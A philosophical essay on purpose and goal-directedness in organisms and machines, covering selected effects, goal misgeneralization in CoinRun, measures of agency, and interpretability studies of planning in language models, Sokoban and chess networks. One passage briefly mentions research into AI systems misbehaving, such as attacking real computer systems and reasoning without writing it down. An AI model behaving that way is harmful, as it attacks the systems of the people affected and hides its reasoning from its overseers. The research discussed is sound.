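Carriers make up 57% of the population after 100 generations and more than 99% after 200. If the food had been soft all along, broad teeth would have brought no advantage and the gene would have stayed rare. If the food turns soft only in generation 201, that generation will still grow broad teeth, because future meals have no effect on the genes. Aristotle thought coincidence could not explain this link between teeth and diet.

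Larry Wright gave a general formula for such cases in his 1973 paper "Functions": the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function.

This formula, like the similar one for goals, covers too much. Under it, the ice in a cracked rock would have the function of keeping the crack open. Ruth Millikan and others therefore built past selection into the definition. An effect of a trait is a selected effect if the trait exists now because it was selected in the past for having that effect. The ice has no selected effect, because it does not descend from earlier ice that outlasted other ice by keeping cracks open.

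Selected effects also help with two difficulties about purpose. The first is explaining why a bear's DNA carries information for fur but not for being a football mascot. Warm fur affected which bears left cubs, and their appeal to football teams did not. The second is explaining what makes something a fault. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, because that is what kept hearts in existence, so it is defective. Oddly, the account also implies that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble a perfect copy of a heart, the copy would pump just as well but have no function. Selected effects explain why hearts exist, but explaining how a heart works still requires describing its muscle and valves.

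Biologists call apparent purposes of this kind "teleonomy", a word Colin Pittendrigh introduced in 1958. In 1974 Ernst Mayr applied it to any process or behaviour that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Nahas recounts that Mayr considered the problem of teleology solved, since natural selection produces the genetic program and the growing organism carries it out. Yudkowsky instead uses the word for the evolutionary explanation itself. Mayr's definition concerns a program running now, and as worded it would fit a computer, whereas a selected effect depends on history. Nahas objects that teleonomy, like cybernetics, leaves out the agent whose goal it is. That objection may matter for whether an organism has an intrinsic purpose, but it does not affect the explanation of why teeth are broad.

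### Sugar, fibre and salt

What helped our ancestors usually helps us too, so explaining a trait by its purpose tends to give the same predictions as explaining it by past selection. Yudkowsky's post on teleology describes a case where the predictions differ. Taste buds serve nutrition. If that purpose explained what people like to eat, people who get plenty of calories but too little fibre and too few vitamins should crave fibre and vitamins. Sugar and fat were scarce for most of human history, so past selection predicts that people will crave them even when they already eat too much, and sales of chocolate bars support this prediction.

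Sales are rough evidence, since advertising and price also affect them. A defender of purposes could add that taste buds were always for finding energy, and that they still find it. But the defender would be choosing that purpose by asking what our ancestors lacked, so the explanation would be historical. Diet drinks are a clearer test, since they provide almost no energy. People enjoy them because the sweetener acts on the same receptors as sugar.

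Some appetites do follow present needs. Rats short of sodium seek out salt because low sodium triggers hormones that increase their appetite for it. Selection can therefore produce an animal that responds to what it lacks now, but only by giving it a way to detect the lack.

### A coin at the end of every level

People care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, although evolution selected for descendants. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) draw this comparison in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to introduce a similar failure in machines. They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded actions become more likely.

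Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. The researchers trained the network on 100,000 different levels, over 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

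They found similar results in other games:

| Training | Test | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A choice between a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

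Counting coins would not have revealed the problem in CoinRun. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it almost as often, in 55.50% of levels, because a coin is often on the way to the end. The small difference may come from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The intended purpose, collecting coins, predicts the wrong behaviour here. The history of rewards is a better guide but still leaves the behaviour uncertain, because heading for the coin and heading right led to the same place during training, so both would have earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to pick up whichever stand-in for the goal is easier to learn. If a trained network has anything like a selected effect, it is presumably getting coins, because only coins brought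 reward. To predict what the network will do when the coin moves, we also need to know what it learned to respond to.

One network can contain two stand-ins. In this type of training, a part called the critic estimates how much reward is coming, and another, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

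Training produced the intended goal more often when it included levels where the coin was not at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in everything except the coin's position, and that variety did not help.

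These networks were small, and each learned a single game. Today's language models receive many of their goals as written instructions, and associations from training may interfere with those instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key 67% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had chosen a route at random.

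Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but they did not test it by altering the training. Some of the pickups may also have added no steps, because the key could lie on a shortest route. Still, the main instruction had much more influence than the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with no door, whereas the CoinRun network generally ignored its coin and often got it only in passing.

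### A mouse that would have gone the other way

A reductionist might try to define goals by how a system would respond if its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A company, for example, would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

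Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the left or the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If it chooses left, its chance is 1 minus this.

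| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |

In the last row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse does best by heading away from the cheese and slipping towards it. A mouse that switches sides as shown in the table is an agent on this definition, but one that always turns right is not, even if the cheese is nearly always on the right.

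We can also use the definition to separate ends from means. Suppose we arrange for the mouse to get cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it wants only cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. If it wants to be on the right as an end in itself, it will keep adjusting.

An arrow in the diagram by Kenton and colleagues seems to point backwards in time. It runs from the rule for where the cheese is to the mouse's rule for choosing, although the mouse reaches the cheese only after it has chosen. They note this, and compare their definition with the researcher Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are ways for the future to influence the past.

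The arrow doesn't mean that a later outcome affects an earlier choice, because the mouse can learn of a change only from events before it chooses. Suppose it has learned over 200 trials to go right. If we put the cheese on the left in trial 201 only, and the mouse cannot see or smell it, it will go right as usual. If we keep the cheese mostly on the left from then on, the mouse will fail more often, and by trial 300, say, it will be going left. Its choice in trial 300 depends on the failures in trials 201 to 299, not on the outcome of trial 300. The diagram doesn't show this order because it uses a single point for where the cheese is in all the trials. Kenton and colleagues explain the arrow by repeated trials of this sort. A person could instead be told of the change, but that too would happen before the choice.

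Simple machines are adapted even earlier, when they are designed. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They make a similar argument about trained networks. The finished CoinRun network no longer learns, but training would have produced a different network if the coins had been in other places.

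This fits the explanation of teeth by selection, since a lineage of animals also changes over generations when its food changes. But by the same reasoning, a lineage together with natural selection might count as an agent, although selection does not look ahead. The definition seems better for testing whether consequences have shaped a behaviour than whether something plans. It may also apply differently to language models than to older networks, because a language model can change its moves without retraining if it is told in its instructions that left and right are reversed.

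### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. They compare it with a series of imaginary mice that all want cheese but pursue it more or less reliably, and choose the one that predicts the real mouse best. Here that is one that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability this model gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a random guess:

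0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always fled from it, because the measure registers any systematic relation to the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying the score by a plus or minus sign would distinguish approach from flight.

In one test of the measure, a simulated walker crossed a windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the walker's moves became more random. It also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, even though in this case the walker always followed the best possible route. Many routes lead to an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the walker was pursuing it. A low score can therefore reflect an easy task rather than a weak goal.

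Another difficulty is that a machine may fail at a task because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

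In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall, so random pairs average 16 cm. If the model's measuring ability alone would let it average 17.8 cm, but it actually averages 16.9, it has gained 0.9 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8, and its score is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded. None was fully goal-directed on the tasks that required gathering information, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than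 the typical error of a single reading, which is about 1 cm for a 10 cm block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. But they measured only how well the models pursued the goals in their instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that took few measurements might have been pursuing brevity very effectively.

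Arghal and colleagues also accounted for mistaken beliefs. They used the model's internal activity to decode a rough map of where it seemed to place itself and the goal square. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about location, much as a driver might head to a shop's old address.

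### Whether the goal belongs to the machine or to the description

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We could predict a thermostat from the physics of its metal strip, from its design, or by supposing that it wants the room at 20 °C. Dennett thinks attributing beliefs and desires is justified when it helps us predict. Doing so adds little when we predict a thermostat, but we could hardly predict a person without it.

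Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. They argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that several descriptions may fit equally well. For example, a mouse may be described as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. They also imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good and the measure gives zero however hard the mouse searches, as it would for the cat at the empty mousehole. This is a weakness if we test the mouse in that maze alone, but if we test it in many mazes, some with cheese, its searching will show up in the score.

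Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside machines. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different settings can serve the same goal. But they admit that the program may have been the wrong kind, and giving each network examples of both tasks might well have shown which one it had learned.

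They are right that the observer makes choices. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score depends heavily on which variables one measures, and that any machine without randomness gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to do what it does. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on what the model includes. But these choices don't make the answer a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, we can get the speed wrong. Similarly, anyone who correctly calculates how well wanting cheese predicts the 80% mouse's behaviour will get 0.19. Dennett himself argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns we find by taking the intentional stance are real.

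These measures find a relation between a machine's behaviour and a description of a goal, and experiments can rule out some descriptions. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "stop at the wall". Rajcic and Søgaard give a case in which no such experiment is possible. An astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus. They are the same planet, so nobody could move one without the other, and both descriptions predict the same course for her spacecraft.

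## Neural networks that plan ahead

Moving the coin in CoinRun changed the game but not the network. Researchers can also keep the task fixed and change a state inside the network. This is like changing the supermarket's location on a driver's mental map, without moving the real supermarket, and seeing where she goes. Nobody can do that to a driver, but researchers can read and overwrite every number in a neural network.

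For an experiment of this kind to be convincing, researchers have to find a state that exists before the outcome, change it, and show that the behaviour then aims at a different outcome. The earlier steps should change too, because if only the last step changes, the state may not have influenced them.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes rhyming couplets difficult because the second line has to make sense and also end on the right sound. A model could improvise, looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Finding out which method a model uses tests whether it contains a goal representation, a present state that stands for the outcome and helps to steer behaviour towards it. It doesn't test for backward causation, because both explanations use only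 present causes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They interpreted each feature by looking at the passages of text that activate it, and then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected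 it to improvise. The end of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, which had activated the features for the two words.

The researchers then altered the model's state at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like", which had led up to "rabbit", also disappeared. They also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

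One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line leads naturally to its last word, but the word doesn't rhyme. Anyone who predicted the line from the goal of rhyming would have been wrong, like someone who predicted a misinformed driver's route from the shop's real location. Injecting "green" also doesn't make the model write "green" regardless of where it is injected. In the carrot couplet, the researchers tried the same change at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

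In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues count this as a success, which seems fair, but it suggests that the state they altered concerns the animal as well as the word.

The evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may have had no plan, or the substitute network may have lacked the right features. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. The substitute network imitates the original imperfectly. It also copies the model's attention, the process that carries information from one token to another, without explaining why it goes where it does.

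The changes to the model's output are better evidence than the tracing, because they happened in Claude itself. But to suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, so the experiment shows what effects the state can have more clearly than how much effect it has in ordinary use.

### Models that plan and models that improvise

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's internal numbers are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *What's the Plan?* and add that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model, they averaged the internal activity at the end of 85 lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added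 the result to the model's activity at the end of a new first line.

After a line ending in "a bird's wing", for example, the model Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To test whether the rhyme had influenced the earlier words, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that planning is present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters, though it is weaker in small ones.

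This conclusion is open to question because the steering worked in every model when the researchers applied it to the last word of the first line, the word the second line has to rhyme with. A poet who misheard "wing" as "light" would also produce the wrong rhyme, even if she improvised the whole line. Steering at the line break is a better test because the model has already read the word by then. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

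Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what researchers can read at the line break with what the model uses. They trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the coming rhyme word from the model's internal activity. In the three families of models they studied, the larger models had more readable information at the line break. In Gemma 3, for instance, the probe was more accurate at the line break than one token later, by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

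They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the model switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the replacement did almost nothing, although the probe could read the rhyme there too. These models kept relying on the last word of the first line. The Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one, so size alone does not explain the difference. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%, but it is far above the near-zero results for the other two models.

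Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe doesn't establish that a model plans. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has predictable future outputs, but it doesn't plan them. Hanna and Ameisen require a planning state both to cause a later word and to shape the words that lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen found such states in short phrases. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to be prepared for "accountant". Qwen3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Making these features five times as strong in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. The "accountant" feature is also active in texts that involve no planning, so it seems to count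 as part of a plan because of when it is active and what it causes, not because it is a special kind of feature.

In couplets, the same models mostly improvised. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of verse became active, and the model's attention went back to the first line for the sound. Steering the rhyme features toward a new rhyme made the larger models produce it in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word and kept steering while the model supplied another. The model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written under steering, so the altered words had not made the new rhyme more likely.

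This seems to conflict with the results of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. The difference may be partly because Maar and colleagues looked for any preparation above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the altered line prepared for the new rhyme better than the original did. Slight preparation could pass the first test and fail the second. It is safer to say that models of this size can carry a rhyme forward than that they usually write whole lines towards it.

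Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. The model predicts each word of an existing text, so the text supplies the right "an" even if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own earlier words, may put more pressure on it to plan, but they did not test this. Their largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters.

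### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Nobody had given it a planner or an explicit model of how the boxes move, though its design let it do three rounds of internal calculation before each move.

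The board has 8 × 8 squares, and each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers the direction from which the player would next step onto a square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer. The correct answers came from what the network went on to do in 3,000 games, and the researchers then tested the probes on new games. The probes did far better than probes given only the layout of the board.

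When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one level, the arrows first marked a tempting route that would not work, then a longer one that would. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

The arrows describe future moves, so the researchers could label their training examples only after the network had made those moves. But in a new game, the probe decodes the plan from numbers that exist before the moves. The researchers use the network's later behaviour to interpret these numbers, but that behaviour does not help produce them.

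To alter the network's plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted a trial as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar strength.

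| Layer altered | Player took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The altered numbers explain the detour, since the short route was still open on the board. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also moved to the long route. The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the network. The levels were also artificial: the researchers designed 25 of each kind and turned or reflected them to make 200. They also blocked the short route in the network's numbers again at every step. Even so, the difference in the third layer is hard to attribute to disturbance alone.

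This experiment changed the network's route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. In the experiment with Claude, the intervention changed the word that the line was heading for. The box experiment therefore shows that the network has a plan, but not that a separate state represents its goal. The tendency to put boxes on targets may lie in the network's fixed weights, which are also present causes.

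### Looking ahead in chess

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, that proposes moves from the current position. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network's activity on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move it chose.

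Jenner and colleagues describe parts of the network as moving information "forward and backward in time", for example from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This happens within one calculation, before any piece has moved. The possible later move affects the choice because the network already contains information about it, even if the opponent then plays something else and so the move never takes place.

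Later work extended and qualified this result. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its behaviour varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Similarly, rats with a long-practised habit can act against what they know about the food. A network may therefore contain the right plan and still make a different move. This is another reason to test what a state does as well as what a probe can read from it.

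### Explaining a network in principle and in practice

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of networks at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people know exactly what happens in a network mathematically but not what it means. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion parameters, and for each token it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Someone doing one of these operations per second would need about 1,700 years to work out the next token. Every step would be arithmetic on numbers already available, with no reference to a rhyme.

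In principle, then, efficient causes explain the whole line. We can check that nothing is missing by running the model again with the same text, weights and random numbers. If the computer does its arithmetic in the same order, the model will write the same line, whatever happens to the poem afterwards.

In practice, we would learn very little from 1,700 years of arithmetic about how the model would continue a different first line. Finding the state for "rabbit" is more useful, because it explains why the model wrote both "like" and the last word, and shows what to change to get a different line.

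Such explanations are still scarce, and some research teams no longer mainly aim for complete ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems, such as attacks on real computer systems, and the concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move at Google DeepMind away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

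None of this is evidence that a future event or an irreducible purpose is at work, because the calculation is complete without either. But researchers have few summaries of its billions of operations in terms that people can use. For about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, nobody has identified a state that plays the role of the planned word. This scarcity counts against reductionists who think that mechanistic explanations can already replace talk of goals.

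Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, although he calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network, but he reports that 99% to 100% are easy to interpret after later improvements to the network's design. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Even if they are right, describing each neuron would only begin to explain how millions of them together produce a particular line.

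A partial explanation can be enough for a particular question. Ma and Rui did not need to understand all of Gemma to trace most of the effect at its line break to five attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word of the first line, Gemma produced the new rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break.

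People still predict these systems by their goals because it is quick and often works. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so even researchers who can read every number in a model still ask about its aims. Someone who gives a capable model the first line of a couplet, ending in "fright", can expect the second to end in a word like "night" without knowing any of the model's weights. The same prediction works for Gemma 3 27B, which relies on its state at the line break, and for Llama 3.1 70B, which relies on the word "fright" itself. But we have to know how each model finds its rhyme to predict which one will change it when a researcher alters the state at the line break.

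## Pocket calculators and whether computation presupposes purpose

A computer chip contains voltages, and we treat some of them as numbers when we say that Gemma finds a rhyme by doing billions of additions and multiplications. If they count as numbers only because people use the chip for arithmetic, then explaining a machine's goals by what it computes already assumes a purpose. To avoid this circularity, a reductionist has to give up at least one of two claims, that machines have goals because of what they compute and that what a machine computes depends on somebody's purpose.

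### What a calculator should show for 68 + 57

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person has always meant plus by "+" rather than quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Feser (2012) asks the same question about machines in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Suppose a calculator has only ever handled numbers below 57. It has shown 22 for 12 + 10 and 112 for 56 + 56, and both answers fit quus as well as plus. Someone then enters 68 + 57. If the calculator is an adding machine, 125 is right and 5 is a malfunction, but if it is a quadding machine, the reverse is true.

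Arithmetic does not settle whether "+" on a calculator stands for addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone thinks, but it is the correct answer to "68 + 57" only if "+" stands for addition. The calculator raises the second issue, since nobody doubts what the sum is.

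Suppose the connections to the two left-hand digits of a calculator's display come loose, so that 125 appears as 5. The owner would call this a fault, though a commenter on Feser's post points out that a part that stops conducting isn't always faulty, since engineers design fuses to blow. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports a 1984 lecture in which Kripke argued more generally that a physical object malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. We rarely notice this because we know roughly what the designers of our calculators intended. If a calculator "just fell from the sky", we could not appeal to a designer.

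### Looking at the wiring

Several of Feser's readers replied that one could open the calculator and look. A personal web page, *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, makes the same reply, that "the programming is the wiring". An adding circuit handles 68 + 57 the same way as 12 + 10, column by column, carrying where necessary. A quadding circuit needs extra circuitry to check whether either number is 57 or more and, if so, to output 5. The two machines would therefore differ physically even if neither had ever received a number that large.

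This is a good answer to Feser's claim that no physical feature of a computer can determine whether it is adding or quadding, if the claim is about what the machine will do. It is a weaker answer if the claim is about what the machine ought to do. An eight-digit calculator shows an error message for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 because the sum has nine digits. Its wiring fits both "addition, as far as the digits allow" and "a function that equals the sum up to 99,999,999 and gives an error above that". We choose the first description because we know what people want from calculators. The *Notes* in effect concede this, since they also say that a computer is "just doing what it's doing" and that bugs appear only when someone has a view of what it should be doing.

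Another reply is that the calculator would have shown 125 if it had not malfunctioned. Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, answers that this assumes the program was addition. He is right, but we can avoid the assumption by saying instead that the calculator would have shown 125 if its connections had held. This is a physical fact, and citing it is not circular. Edward Stabler likewise argues, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's criticisms without circularity. But the fact about the connections doesn't establish that a calculator with sound connections sets the standard for one with loose connections.

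### Searle on ones and zeros

The philosopher John Searle denied that a machine contains even ones and zeros until someone assigns them. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that computation is a matter of syntax, the manipulation of symbols by formal rules, and that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. In his view, people assign computational states to a physical system rather than discover them there. Similarly, evolution might produce an object shaped like a chair, but the object would function as a chair only if someone sat on it or regarded it as one.

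Searle claimed that some pattern in the movement of the molecules in the wall behind him matches the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. He thought a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. His main argument was that the symbols would still depend on an observer.

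A single logic gate illustrates the dependence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses a gate of this kind:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Read with high = 1 | Read with low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

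The gate computes AND on the first reading, since the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR on the other. The same happens with an adding circuit that has eight wires for each number. Someone who treats high voltage as 1 and enters 68 and 57 will read 125. Someone who treats low voltage as 1, both when entering the same numbers and when reading the result, will get 126. So a circuit that adds also computes "the sum plus one", and nothing in the circuit favours either description.

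*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies that labels depend on an observer but causal structure does not. Whichever voltage we call 1, this gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, which we can confirm by changing an input. This seems correct, and it is enough for the experiments on language models. Researchers who suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude altered physical states in a chip, and the line would have changed under any convention about which voltage is 1. However, the reply does not establish that the circuit is an adder, because causal structure alone does not make it one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* also leaves open whether relations to an environment or a purpose help determine what a system computes.

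Reductionists can go further and leave computation out of the explanation. Searle contrasts computers with thermostats, which we define by their physical effects. The account of the bending strip and the gas valve did not depend on calling anything a symbol, so the charge of circularity does not apply to it. We could explain the calculator in the same way, by how pressing a key changes voltages and how those voltages light up parts of the display. Searle would agree that the causes are physical, since he held that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware that runs it. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) similarly remarks that the physical process, not the computation, causes the position of a switch.

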